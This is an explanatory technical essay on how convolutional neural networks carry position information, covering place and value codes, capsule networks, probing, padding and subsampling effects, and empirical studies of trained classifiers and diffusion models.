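# Whether convolutional networks explicitly encode what an object is and where it is

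## Convolutional networks, position, and what "explicit" means

A convolutional neural network processes an image by applying the same small grids of weights at every location. Such networks classify photographs, read handwriting and find faces, and many of these tasks depend on both what an object is (its identity) and where it is (its position). The design suits identity better than position, because the weights are the same everywhere and the network receives no coordinates, so it has no obvious way to register that a face is near the left edge of the picture. Researchers can nonetheless often recover positions from the numbers inside a trained network. The network may encode the position, or the recovery procedure may have learned to compute it. Which description is right depends partly on facts about networks and partly on what one means by "explicit".

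### A convolution on a six-by-six image

Take a greyscale image of six rows and six columns. It is black (0) except for a vertical bar of three white pixels (1) in column 2:

```
0 0 0 0 0 0
0 1 0 0 0 0
0 1 0 0 0 0
0 1 0 0 0 0
0 0 0 0 0 0
0 0 0 0 0 0
```

A filter is a small grid of weights. The one in this example is three by three, with 1s down its middle column and 0s elsewhere. A convolution lays the filter over a patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel beneath it, adds up the products, and repeats this at every location. When the filter is centred on row 3, column 2, it covers the whole bar and the sum is 3. One row higher or lower the sum is 2, two rows away it is 1, and everywhere else it is 0. Most networks then add a constant and replace negative results with zero. With a constant of −2, only the location at row 3, column 2 has a nonzero value, which is 1. The resulting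 grid of values is called a feature map, and each location in it is called a cell.

A layer normally has many filters, and each produces its own feature map, or channel. Suppose this layer has a second filter, with its 1s along the middle row, which detects horizontal bars. Each cell now holds two numbers, which are (1, 0) at the centre of a vertical bar, (0, 1) at the centre of a horizontal bar, and (0, 0) elsewhere.

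At the edge of the image, part of the filter extends past the border. Zero padding surrounds the image with zeros to fill this gap, which keeps the feature map at six by six. Without it, the filter fits in only four by four places. The stride is the number of pixels between one placement of the filter and the next. A stride of 2 shrinks the map to three by three and saves computation, but the filter can miss a feature that lies between placements. With placements centred on columns 1, 3 and 5, it misses the bar in column 2 but finds it if the bar moves one pixel to the right.

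The receptive field of a cell is the region of the image that can affect it. Here that is a patch of three by three pixels. A second layer of three-by-three filters at stride 1 would have receptive fields of five by five, and further layers would have larger ones. Receptive fields can grow quickly, as in the small network for handwritten digits in *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules* (Sabour, Frosst and Hinton, 2017). It takes images of 28 by 28 pixels and applies nine-by-nine filters at stride 1, then nine-by-nine filters at stride 2. The resulting grid is six by six, and each cell has a receptive field of 17 by 17 pixels, more than a third of the image.

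If the bar slides two columns to the right, the active cell moves from column 2 to column 4 and its value stays at 1. The feature map shifts with the input and is otherwise unchanged, a property called translation equivariance. Global average pooling then replaces each feature map with its mean. One active cell among 36 gives a mean of 1/36 wherever that cell is, so every vertical bar yields the pair (1/36, 0) and every horizontal bar yields (0, 1/36). The output stays the same when the input shifts, which is called translation invariance. Many classifiers end this way, with a final set of weights that turns the pooled numbers into a score for each class.

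### The position of a cell and the position of an object

People who ask whether a convolutional network encodes position may mean either of two questions, which can have different answers. One is whether a cell encodes its own absolute position, meaning its place in the image frame regardless of what the image shows there. The other is whether the network encodes the position of a particular object.

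In the toy layer, a cell with a vertical bar on it contains (1, 0) whether it is at row 3, column 2 or at row 5, column 6, so the cell's values do not encode its absolute position. The map as a whole still encodes the bar's position, because one can look up which cell is active.

We can build the opposite case just as easily by adding a third channel that holds the column number, so that every cell in column 2 contains a 2 whether or not there is a bar. Each cell now carries half of its absolute position, its column but not its row. But the new channel alone gives no information about any object, and its average is 3.5 for every image.

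Real networks don't fit either case exactly. For example, zero padding makes cells near the border differ from cells in the middle, and later layers can spread that difference inward. But the distinction still applies. An experimenter who recovers the column number from every cell of a trained network has shown that each cell carries information about its own position, but still has to show that the network encodes where the dog is.

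### Place codes and value codes

A network can represent an object's position in two ways. A place code represents position by which cell is active. For example, summing each column of the vertical-bar channel gives (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0) for a bar in column 2 and (0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0) for a bar in column 5. A value code represents position by how strongly a unit is active, so a single unit has an activation of 2 for the bar in column 2 and 5 for the bar in column 5.

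A short formula converts the first form into the second. If a₁ to a₆ are the column sums, then

x = (1·a₁ + 2·a₂ + 3·a₃ + 4·a₄ + 5·a₅ + 6·a₆) / (a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + a₄ + a₅ + a₆)

which gives 2 for the bar in column 2. The multipliers 1 to 6 are nowhere in the feature map, though. Whoever does the conversion has to supply them, or learn them. This is the main reason why a decoder that outputs correct coordinates does not settle what the network encodes: a place code contains everything the decoder needs except the table that turns cells into numbers.

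The codes have different strengths. If there are bars in columns 2 and 5, the place code has two active cells, but the formula returns 3.5, which is not near either bar. A value code can hold fractions of a pixel and is convenient for arithmetic, such as adding an offset to a position or checking that two parts of an object are the right distance apart.

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, built a research programme on this contrast. *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules* uses the terms "place-coded" and "rate-coded". The second is another name for the value code and recalls a neuron's firing rate. Hinton, Krizhevsky and Wang made the underlying complaint earlier, in *Transforming Auto-encoders* (2011), where they argued that convolutional networks were "misguided in what they are trying to achieve". Repeated subsampling leaves high-level features with very uncertain positions. This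 helps a network ignore small shifts, but recognising whose face is in a picture requires the exact spatial relation between nose and mouth.

### Capsules: an attempt to build the value code in

Their remedy was the capsule, a small group of units that outputs both the probability that some visual entity is present and the entity's pose, which in the simplest version is just its x and y. The position of a whole can then be calculated from the positions of its parts. Suppose a mouth capsule outputs the position (10, 20) and mouths sit 6 rows below the centre of a face. The predicted face centre is then (10, 14). If a nose capsule outputs (10, 15) and noses sit 1 row below the centre, it predicts the same face centre, so there is probably a face. The full scheme replaces these offsets with matrices, which also cover rotation and scale.

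The transforming auto-encoder was a way to train such capsules. The network receives an image and a desired shift (Δx, Δy), and has to output the shifted image. Each capsule computes p, x and y from the input. The network adds Δx to x and Δy to y, passes the sums to units that draw the capsule's contribution to the output image, and multiplies that contribution by p. The output is correct only if x and y behave as coordinates, so the network has to learn a value code, even though no one specifies what entity to look for or where the origin is. Hinton and colleagues trained 30 capsules on handwritten digits and plotted one capsule's x output for each digit image before and after a shift of three pixels. The values moved by the right amount, except near the limit of the capsule's range. Training had already included relative shifts of up to four pixels, so the experiment checks that the code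 exists but doesn't test it far outside the training range.

They acknowledged that a capsule cannot represent two instances of its entity at the same time, because it has only one set of pose outputs. This is the problem described in 3.5. They proposed to reduce it by giving the lowest capsules very small regions to cover, which amounts to keeping a place code at the lowest level.

The 2017 network follows that plan. Sabour and colleagues describe location as place-coded in the low-level capsules, where it is indicated by which capsule is active, and increasingly rate-coded at higher levels. Their six-by-six grid has 32 capsules per cell, or 1,152 in all, and each capsule is a vector of 8 numbers. The layer above has only ten capsules, one per digit, each a vector of 16 numbers. The length of a digit capsule's vector represents the probability that the digit is present, and its direction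 represents everything else about the digit. A "squashing" step keeps the length below 1 by changing a length of s to s²/(1 + s²), so that 3 becomes 0.9 and 0.1 becomes about 0.01.

Between the two levels runs a procedure named routing by agreement:

1. Each lower capsule multiplies its vector by a learned matrix to produce a prediction for each digit capsule.
2. Each digit capsule takes a weighted sum of the predictions and squashes it. At the start every lower capsule spreads its output equally over the ten digits.
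3. Where a prediction has a large scalar product with the digit capsule's output, the weight on that connection goes up, and the others go down.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat, three times in the best version.

Here, each grid cell has its own matrices. The network can use them to store the table that turns cells into numbers, so an outside decoder doesn't have to supply it.

There is only limited evidence that the digit capsules held position as a number. The network made 0.25% errors on the standard digit test, against 0.39% for an ordinary convolutional network with more than four times as many parameters. On digits with small distortions that were absent from both networks' training data, a capsule network scored 79% and a conventional one 66%. These scores measure recognition, and many different internal codes could produce them. For a more direct test, Sabour and colleagues slightly changed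 single numbers in a digit's vector and looked at how a decoder, trained along with the network, redrew the digit. One of the 16 numbers almost always controlled width. In one of their examples, a single number changed width and translation together, so position was encoded in some form but not cleanly separated into its own number.

Capsule networks did not replace ordinary ones. In *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale*, Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues (2023) noted that nobody had extended the 2017 architecture to reasonably sized datasets and argued that it most likely cannot be done. They also argued that the trained networks lack the hierarchy of parts and wholes that was the main idea behind the design. Their criticism does not affect the distinction between place and value codes, which applies to any network with a grid.

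### Probes, and three things "explicit" can mean

Researchers usually study what an ordinary network holds with a probe, a small model trained to predict some property from the network's activations while the network's own weights stay frozen. In the toy layer, a probe for column position would take the 36 values of a channel as input and have one weight per cell. Because the experimenter chooses the property and supplies the right answers, a probe can succeed for reasons that have little to do with the network, so careful studies add controls.

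Most probes are linear, meaning they compute a weighted sum. Visual neuroscientists similarly record from many neurons and test whether a weighted sum of the responses can tell one object from another. They reason that one further neuron could compute roughly such a sum followed by a threshold. This tests the form of the information as well as its presence, because information can be fully present in the responses even when a linear readout can't extract it.

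In the toy image, the raw pixels determine whether a bar is vertical or horizontal, yet no weighted sum of pixels can tell the two apart at all positions. In any block of three by three pixels, three vertical bars side by side cover each pixel once, and so do three horizontal bars stacked on top of each other. For any choice of weights, the three vertical bars therefore have the same total score as the three horizontal ones, so no threshold can have all the vertical scores above it and all the horizontal scores below. After the convolution and pooling, one number is enough to tell them apart. The bar's column, by contrast, can be computed exactly from a weighted sum of raw pixels (with each pixel weighted by one third of its column number), but is lost after pooling. On this blank background, then, a probe that finds position in an early layer may only be finding information that a weighted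 sum of the input already gives.

Philosophers of mind have also debated the difference between containing information and representing it explicitly. Steiner (2005), in *Mental Explicitness*, contrasts two standard accounts of explicit representation. The classical account, which he finds in Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, requires a distinct physical unit that encodes the content by its own form. A unit with the activation 2 for column 2 comes close to that. The procedural account, which he associates with David Kirsh, Andy Clark and others, makes explicitness depend on how the system accesses the content, which for Kirsh means how much computation it takes. For example, 391/17 and 23 are the same number, but only the second can be used without further computation. Steiner rejects both accounts in favour of one nearer to the classical. The procedural account is still attractive for networks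 because it makes explicitness relative to the part of the network that uses the representation. A layer with a separate weight for every cell can turn a place code into a column number in one step, but a further convolution can't do the same because it applies the same weights at every cell.

Daniel Dennett instead distinguished three kinds of representation, according to Spitzer's *Tacit Representations and Artificial Intelligence* (2016). A representation is explicit if the system physically stores it and can interpret and use it, implicit if it follows logically from what the system stores explicitly, and tacit if it is built into the way the system works. His example of the tacit kind is a pocket calculator, which adds correctly although no rule of arithmetic is written inside it. Spitzer defends tacit representation as genuine representation because the circuitry carries information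 about how to add and has the function of adding. A convolutional network's equal treatment of all positions looks tacit in this sense, since it comes from weight sharing and a probe on the activations would not detect it.

The claim that a network explicitly encodes where an object is may therefore mean any of three things, and each needs its own test.

- Position is *readable* if a simple readout recovers it from the activations.
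- It is *general* if that same readout also works for new objects and at held-out positions, where no training example was placed.
- It is *used* if the network's own later computation depends on position in that form, so that a change to the encoded position changes what the network does.

A probe can read position from a code and still fail at positions missing from its training data. Suppose the column probe starts with weights of zero and is trained on bars in every column except 5. The cells of column 5 are inactive in every training example, so their weights stay at zero, and when a bar appears there the probe outputs only its constant term. With a value code, the probe has a single weight to learn, and bars in the other columns are enough to determine it. Cells in real feature maps have overlapping receptive fields, which makes this failure less severe, but the difference between the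 codes remains.

A network also does not necessarily use the position information that a probe can read from its features. Suppose the toy network classifies bars as vertical or horizontal by comparing its two pooled averages. A linear probe on the feature maps recovers the bar's column without error. If we move the active value in the vertical-bar channel from column 2 to column 5, the probe's output changes from 2 to 5, but the average stays at 1/36 and the network's decision does not change. Hinton and colleagues described the same situation in the convolutional networks of their day, where a pool of neighbouring units passes on the activity of its strongest member. The location of that member may help to reconstruct the image during training, but the higher levels do not use it. With local pools, only some of the position information is lost, because later layers still receive information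 about which pool was active.

A network can also use position information that a linear probe misses. Suppose two units are both on or both off when the bar is in the left half of the image, and exactly one of them is on when it is in the right half. No weighted sum of the two units separates left from right, but one more layer of the network can.

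## Theory: how a convolution can and cannot carry position

The toy network with the vertical bar lost the bar's column when it averaged its feature maps. A short proof shows that any network of that kind loses the position of any object in the same way if a few conditions hold. Ordinary networks violate some of these conditions, so position can survive pooling.

### Pooling an equivariant map

Take a single row of pixels that extends without end in both directions, and write x(t) for the value at position t. A filter with the three weights a, b and c gives

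y(t) = a·x(t − 1) + b·x(t) + c·x(t + 1)

Now move the image s places to the right, so that the new image is x′(t) = x(t − s). The output becomes

y′(t) = a·x(t − s − 1) + b·x(t − s) + c·x(t − s + 1) = y(t − s)

which is the old output moved s places to the right. The proof works because a, b and c do not depend on t. It carries over to larger filters and to two dimensions. Adding a constant or replacing negative values with zero makes no difference, since both steps treat every cell alike. Each layer in a stack passes the shift on to the next, so the whole stack is translation equivariant.

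Pooling needs a finite frame of, say, N cells. Suppose the object lies on a uniform background that by itself produces the value v in every cell. The object changes the values in some group of cells around it, and the mean of the feature map is

mean = v + (1/N) · (sum of y(t) − v over the cells that the object changes)

When an object moves, the group of feature-map cells it affects moves with it and keeps the same values. As long as the whole group stays inside the frame, global average pooling therefore gives the same mean. This is true of every channel, so the pooled vector is the same wherever the object lies, and no readout can recover the position from it. Global max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each map, has the same property.

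A readout after pooling can therefore recover position only if equivariance or one of the other conditions fails. A textured background breaks one of these conditions, because the object covers different parts of the background as it moves. The network itself can also break them, at the borders and in subsampling. Networks that end in fully connected layers avoid the problem, because these layers have a separate weight for every cell. Kayhan and van Gemert (2020), in *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*, point out that many later designs replaced those layers with global pooling, which in theory made the whole network insensitive to absolute position.

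By the same proof, an equivariant network produces the same values in every cell when the image is uniform, so a cell's values cannot encode its position.

### Zero padding as a source of coordinates

Zero padding breaks the equivariance. Take a row of seven ones and apply the filter [1, 1, 1] three times, with a zero beyond each end:

```
input     1   1   1   1   1   1   1
layer 1   2   3   3   3   3   3   2
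layer 2   5   8   9   9   9   8   5
layer 3  13  22  26  27  26  22  13
```

The input is the same everywhere, but after one layer the end cells differ from the others because the filter covers a zero there. After two layers, two cells at each end differ. After three, only the middle cell still has the value that an endless row of ones would give. The border's effect spreads inward by one cell per layer, or by two if the filter is five wide.

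Each of these rows is symmetric, so a cell's value depends on its distance from the nearer end but not on which end that is. More layers with symmetric filters would preserve this symmetry, but an asymmetric filter can break it. The filter [1, 0, 0] copies each cell's left neighbour into that cell, which turns the seven ones into 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1. A second application gives 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, and after six applications only the last cell holds a 1. If the network carries each of these six shifted rows forward in a separate channel and then adds them to the original row of ones, the result is 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7.

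That is the column number. The toy network in the introduction could have it only if somebody supplied it, but here it comes from shared weights and zero padding. The image doesn't need to supply the ones, because each layer's bias can. The result is a value code for each cell's absolute position.

Hwang and Kang (2022), in *Universal Approximation Property of Fully Convolutional Neural Networks with Zero Padding*, proved that networks made only of zero-padded convolutions and pointwise nonlinearities can approximate any continuous function from a row of d cells to another row of d cells. The approximation can be as close as one likes on any bounded set of inputs. An equivariant network can't do this, since it can't turn a uniform row into a row with a 1 in the second cell and zeros elsewhere.

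Their proof builds such markers explicitly:

1. A layer outputs a constant row of ones. The next layer convolves it and subtracts the value found in the interior, so that only the end cells are nonzero. With suitable weights this leaves a single 1 in the first cell, or in the last.
2. Each further layer can move the marker one cell inward. With n layers the network can mark any of the n − 1 cells nearest to either end.
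3. The network multiplies a marker by a channel computed from the image (they show that it can approximate products), which blanks the channel everywhere except at the marked cell. By adding up such pieces, it can compute a different function of the image at every cell.

For filters three cells wide and rows of d cells, where d is at least four, the minimum depth is d − 1 layers, because it takes that many layers for the last input cell to affect the first output cell. A row of 224 pixels, a common width for photographs, would need 223 layers if no layer shortened the row. The theorem guarantees only that suitable weights exist, and the probing experiments address whether training finds them.

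### Objects that lose part of their response

Borders can also change the response to an object directly, even when the cells carry no border signal. Suppose a black row of seven cells has one white pixel, and the filter [0, 0, 1] copies each cell's right neighbour, which moves the pixel one place to the left. If the pixel starts in cell 7, it moves to cell 6 and the largest value in the feature map is 1. If it starts in cell 1, it moves out of the frame and the largest value is 0. Max pooling therefore gives different results for the two positions. The proof doesn't cover this case because it required the object's whole response to stay inside the frame.

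Kayhan and van Gemert demonstrated this by placing an identical patch in either the top-left or the bottom-right corner of an image and training a network to identify the corner. The network had a single convolutional layer with one five-by-five filter and zero padding, followed by global max pooling, and it classified the images perfectly.

They compared ways of handling borders by counting how often a convolution uses each input location. *Valid* convolution places the filter only where it fits entirely inside the image. *Same* convolution centres the filter on every pixel and fills in the values beyond the border with zeros or, in circular padding, with pixels from the opposite side. *Full* convolution places the filter wherever it overlaps the image, so its output is larger than its input. For an input of seven cells and a filter of width three, the middle column of this table shows the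 counts from their formulas. The last column shows the output of the filter [1, 1, 1] on seven ones.

| Convolution | Times each input cell is used | Output for a uniform row |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 1, 2, 3, 3, 3, 2, 1 | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 |
| Same, zero padding | 2, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 2 | 2, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 2 |
| Same, circular padding | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 |
| Full, zero padding | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 1, 2, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 2, 1 |

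When the numbers in the middle column are uneven, an object near the border can lose part of its response. When the numbers in the last column are uneven, cells near the border differ from interior cells even if the image is uniform. Valid convolution is uneven only in the middle column, so its cells have no border signal, yet Kayhan and van Gemert rank it as the type most open to exploiting location.

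Full convolution is the reverse case. They conclude that it is not sensitive to location, and the table supports this for one layer and an object on a black background. *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks with Zero-Padding* (2023) gives a related theorem that, for patterns surrounded by zeros, padding that enlarges the output preserves translation equivariance without any tuning of the weights. But the table's uniform row shows that full convolution still creates a border signal when the background is not zero, which is usually the case after the first layer has added its constants. Only circular padding removes both effects, but it treats opposite edges of the picture as neighbours.

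Kayhan and van Gemert then tested whether networks would use location when the task did not require it. Each image showed a red block and a green block on a black background, and the class label was the color of the block on the left. In training, the blocks were near the top of the image when red was on the left and near the bottom when green was. One test set kept this arrangement and the other reversed it. The network had four layers and ended in global max pooling.

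| Convolution | Same arrangement | Reversed arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 100.0% | 0.2% |
| Same, zero padding | 99.8% | 8.4% |
| Same, circular padding | 73.7% | 73.7% |
| Full, zero padding | 89.7% | 89.7% |

The results follow the usage counts. With valid convolution, the network classified almost entirely by height and ignored the order of the colours. Changing the position reversed the network's answer, which is evidence that the network used position as well as that position could be read from it. With full convolution, the equal scores indicate that the network didn't use the remaining border signal. However, height was a perfect clue in the training data, so the experiment doesn't measure how much ordinary networks rely on location.

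In deeper networks, the effects of the border reach much further inward. Kayhan and van Gemert surrounded their corner images with black borders of increasing width, and an 18-layer network could still learn to separate the two positions with 128 pixels of border on every side. That is more than the 112 pixels between the edge of a 224-pixel photograph and its centre.

### Subsampling and shifts of less than a cell

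Equivariance also fails when a network shrinks its feature maps, even if there are no borders. With a stride of 2, the network keeps every second cell. A two-pixel shift moves the smaller map by one cell, but a one-pixel shift would have to move it by half a cell. The network instead keeps a different set of values, as the stride-2 filter in the introduction did.

*Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (Zhang, 2019) gives an example with the row 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1. Max pooling over pairs, with a stride of 2, turns it into 0, 1, 0, 1. If we first shift the row by one place, wrapping the end around, the result is 1, 1, 1, 1. The average rises from 0.5 to 1, so a readout after global average pooling could detect the shift.

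Zhang splits the operation into two steps. The maximum over each neighbouring pair, taken at every location, gives 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1. This step is equivariant. The network then keeps every second value, and here the equivariance is lost. If S is the sum of all the values and A is the sum with alternating signs (plus for the first value, minus for the second, and so on), the two possible selections add up to

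(S + A)/2 and (S − A)/2

In the example, S is 6 and A is −2, which gives sums of 2 and 4. The sums agree only if A is zero, and A measures the finest detail the row can hold, a pattern that changes from each cell to the next. In signal processing, this error is called *aliasing*. Subsampling makes fine detail look like a coarser pattern.

The standard fix is to blur before subsampling. Zhang's blur turns the two results into 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 and 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, which both average 0.75. *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (Chaman and Dokmanić, 2020) explains why this is only a partial fix. The two rows still contain different values, so the next nonlinearity affects them differently. If the next layer subtracts 0.75 and replaces negative results with zero, the first row becomes 0, 0.25, 0, 0.25 and the second becomes all zeros, so the averages differ again. Stronger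 blurring does not solve this problem.

Chaman and Dokmanić proposed using the image to choose which cells to keep. With a stride of 2, a two-dimensional map has four possible grids of cells, and shifting the image only changes which grid holds which values. Their method keeps the grid with the largest total energy, so it selects the same values before and after the shift. With circular padding and global pooling, the output is then exactly invariant, even in an untrained network. *Alias-Free Convnets* (2023) extended this invariance to shifts by fractions of a pixel by replacing the usual nonlinearity with polynomials. These changes remove position information from the pooled output. Ordinary networks keep that information, and Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, found that, as a result, a shift of a single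 pixel can change their answer from right to wrong.

Each time subsampling halves the resolution, it doubles the smallest shift that moves the feature map by a whole number of cells. Zhang measured this in a network with five such steps and circular padding. Its feature maps followed every shift exactly until the first subsampling, then only shifts by multiples of 2 pixels, then of 4, and so on up to 32 after the fifth. If nothing else breaks the equivariance, moving an object by 32 pixels leaves the pooled vector unchanged. The vector can then reflect where the object lies within a 32-pixel block but not which block it is in. Subsampling alone therefore cannot separate the left side of a photograph from the right, although the image borders can.

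### How much position trained image generators use

These results establish what a network could compute. In *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, Kamb and Ganguli (2024) derived formulas that assume different amounts of position information and compared them with the outputs of trained networks.

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing a little of it at each of many steps. At every step, a network estimates the clean image behind the noisy one. For a finite training set, the best estimate is a weighted average of the training images, with most of the weight on those closest to the noisy image. A model that used this average at every step would always reproduce a training image. Trained models often produce new images, so their estimates must differ from this average. Kamb and Ganguli attribute the difference to two properties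 of convolutions: each output pixel depends only on a patch of the input, and the same rule applies at every position.

Under these constraints, the best estimate for one pixel has the same form as before, with patches in place of whole images. Let q be the noisy patch around the pixel, p a patch from the training images, and p₀ the value at the centre of p. Then

estimate = Σ w(p)·p₀, with w(p) proportional to exp(−‖q − αp‖² / 2σ²)

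where α is the factor by which the noising process has shrunk the image, σ² is the variance of the noise, and the weights add up to 1. What the computation "knows" about position is settled by which training patches enter the sum. In the *local* version, only patches from the same location as the pixel enter, so the formula uses exact absolute position. In the *equivariant local* version, patches from every location enter, and the formula uses no position at all.

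Zero padding gives a version in between. A noisy pixel is practically never exactly zero, so a strip of exact zeros in a patch identifies the border with certainty. The sum then includes only training patches that overlap the padding in the same way. These come from anywhere in the interior for an interior patch, from anywhere along the same edge at the same distance for an edge patch, and from only the same position for a corner patch. In a row of seven cells with patches five wide, the three middle cells share one set of training patches, and each of the other four has its own.

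Kamb and Ganguli trained ResNets and UNets on four sets of small images. The ResNets had a receptive field of 17 by 17 pixels. The UNets, which shrink their feature maps and enlarge them again, had a receptive field that covered the whole 32-by-32 image. They started the networks and the formulas from the same noise and compared the resulting images pixel by pixel. The table shows the median r² over 100 images, where 1 is a perfect match. In the two rows with circular padding, there is no border to detect, so the equivariant formula uses no position.

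| Network and padding | Training images | Equivariant, with any border information | Exact location | Copy of a training image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, zero | Digits (MNIST) | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| ResNet, zero | Clothing (FashionMNIST) | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| ResNet, zero | Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.42 |
| ResNet, zero | Faces (CelebA) | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.47 |
| UNet, zero | Digits | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.70 |
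| UNet, zero | Clothing | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| UNet, zero | Photographs | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.41 |
| UNet, zero | Faces | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| ResNet, circular | Digits | 0.77 | 0.36 | 0.15 |
| ResNet, circular | Photographs | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.35 |

These are close matches for formulas that involve no training, although Kamb and Ganguli did fit one quantity, the patch size at each step, to each network. The patch size starts large and shrinks to three by three pixels, and they could not predict it.

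The comparison between the equivariant and exact-location columns tells us more about position than the height of the scores does. The ResNets behave as if they had only border information. On digits and clothing, the two formulas describe the UNet almost equally well, but on faces the exact-location formula describes it better. The UNet's receptive field reaches the border from every pixel, so the network can in principle determine each pixel's location. Kamb and Ganguli suggest that it does so here because eyes, noses and mouths appear at nearly the same place in every picture of the set. The ResNet had the same faces and padding, but its receptive field is too small for the border to affect pixels near the centre in a single step.

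When circular padding removed the border, the models trained on digits produced more texture and fewer distinct, localised digits, which the formula also predicted. So these networks do use absolute position, but the comparison covers only their outputs and doesn't show how they represent position internally. It is also uninformative for a UNet with self-attention layers, which exchange information across the whole image, because both formulas matched that network equally well, at 0.77.

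Later theory has extended the equivariance result and disputed the explanation for the networks' reliance on small patches. *An analytic theory of convolutional neural network inverse problems solvers* (2026) derives a similar formula for networks that reconstruct an image from incomplete or blurred measurements. In that formula, the best equivariant estimate is a weighted average over every shifted copy of every training image. *Filtered Posterior Mean Collections* (2026) places Kamb and Ganguli's versions in one framework, in which a patch's centre and size determine which shifts may enter the average. According to *Sparsely Supervised Diffusion* (2026), Lukoianov and colleagues showed that the reliance on small patches comes mainly from correlations between pixels in the training images rather than from the convolutional architecture. If so, the training images also help determine how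 many pixels have the border within their effective patch, and therefore how much position information the network uses. The ResNet's limit of 17 by 17 pixels holds either way.

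## Probing frozen networks for absolute position

Shared weights and zero padding are enough to produce a channel that holds the column number, but the proof uses weights chosen for that purpose. Training a network to classify photographs might never produce anything similar. To find out whether it does, Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020), in *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, trained a small probe to output coordinates from the features of frozen classifiers.

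### A coordinate map from frozen features

They used VGG16 and ResNet-152, two classifiers with 16 and 152 layers, both trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They removed the final pooling and classification layers and froze the rest. The test works as follows:

1. An image of 224 by 224 pixels passes through the frozen network, which produces feature maps in five successive blocks of layers.
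2. Interpolation resizes all the maps to 28 by 28 cells, and the maps are stacked into one grid.
3. A single three-by-three convolution, without padding, turns the stack into one output map.
4. Training adjusts this convolution, and nothing else, to bring its output close to a target map.

The target is the same for every image. In the main version it is a horizontal gradient that rises from 0 at the left edge to 1 at the right. Other versions use a vertical gradient, a bright spot that fades outward from the centre (a two-dimensional Gaussian), or stripes.

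The probe is a convolution, which applies the same weights everywhere. Without padding, it cannot create a border signal of its own, so it can give two cells different outputs only if the features around them differ. A probe with a separate constant for each cell could output the gradient without any input.

The training set was 10,533 photographs. The test set included other photographs and plain black, plain white and random-noise images. For comparison, Islam and colleagues also trained the same convolution directly on the pixels. The table shows Spearman's rank correlation between output and target, which is 1 if the output ranks all locations correctly and 0 if the two rankings are unrelated.

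| Target | Input to the probe | Photographs | Black | White | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal gradient | Pixels | 0.012 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| Horizontal gradient | VGG16 | 0.742 | 0.751 | 0.873 | 0.591 |
| Horizontal gradient | ResNet-152 | 0.933 | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.973 |
| Central spot | Pixels | −0.001 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −0.034 |
| Central spot | VGG16 | 0.814 | 0.842 | 0.898 | 0.762 |
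| Central spot | ResNet-152 | 0.936 | 0.953 | 0.964 | 0.971 |
| Horizontal stripes | Pixels | −0.001 | −0.055 | 0.000 | 0.023 |
| Horizontal stripes | VGG16 | 0.405 | 0.532 | 0.576 | 0.375 |
| Horizontal stripes | ResNet-152 | 0.534 | 0.566 | 0.562 | 0.471 |

The baseline for the second score, mean absolute error, is a probe that always answers 0.5. On the gradient, its error ranges from 0 in the middle to 0.5 at the left and right edges, and averages 0.251 over 224 evenly spaced columns. The probe on raw pixels also scored 0.251, so it had learned nothing beyond the average. On photographs, the error was 0.149 with VGG16 and 0.084 with ResNet-152, or about 33 and 19 pixels in an image 224 pixels wide.

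The blank images are the most informative part of the test. A plain white image contains no objects, and an equivariant network would produce identical values in every cell. Yet the ResNet-152 probe, which was trained only on photographs, put the columns of a white image in almost perfect order. On photographs, the content interfered with the probe's predictions. Its largest errors were on faces, people, a cat, an aeroplane and a vase, which Islam and colleagues took as a sign that the same features encode what is present and where.

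This is good evidence that a cell's absolute position is readable, in the introduction's sense, and that the readout works for new images. It doesn't show that the readout works for new positions, because the data were split by image and every training image contains every column. If the border leaves a different, arbitrary pattern of channel values in each column, the probe could learn a suitable number for each pattern and score as well as if the features contained a true coordinate. Training the probe on the left two thirds of the map and scoring it on the right third could distinguish the two cases, but the 2020 experiments did not include such a test. They also concern the positions of cells and don't show that the features encode where an object is.

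### Depth, probe size and padding

When Islam and colleagues gave the probe one block of VGG16 at a time, the correlation for the horizontal gradient rose with depth:

| Block | Correlation | Reach of the padding |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.101 | 2 pixels |
| 2 | 0.344 | 6 pixels |
| 3 | 0.472 | 20 pixels |
| 4 | 0.610 | 48 pixels |
| 5 | 0.657 | 96 pixels |

The last column gives the farthest distance from the edge at which zero padding can still change a cell's value. It is counted from the layout of VGG16, which has two, two, three, three and three convolutions in its blocks and halves the resolution between them. By the end of block 5, padding can affect all but the middle two of the 14 columns of cells, so the rise with depth is what one would expect if the signal starts at the border. Deeper blocks also give the probe more channels, but that can't explain any rise from block 4 to block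 5, which have the same number.

Larger probes recovered more position information. The correlation was 0.542 with a one-by-one filter, which can use only the values in the cell itself. It rose to 0.742 with a three-by-three filter, 0.828 with a seven-by-seven filter, and 0.830 with a stack of three small convolutions. A seven-by-seven filter covers a quarter of the width of the 28-cell map, so some of the information it uses may be spread over many cells. The stack can also compute nonlinear functions, which a single filter cannot. None of these larger probes scored above 0.13 on raw pixels, so the extra capacity helped only when combined with the network's features.

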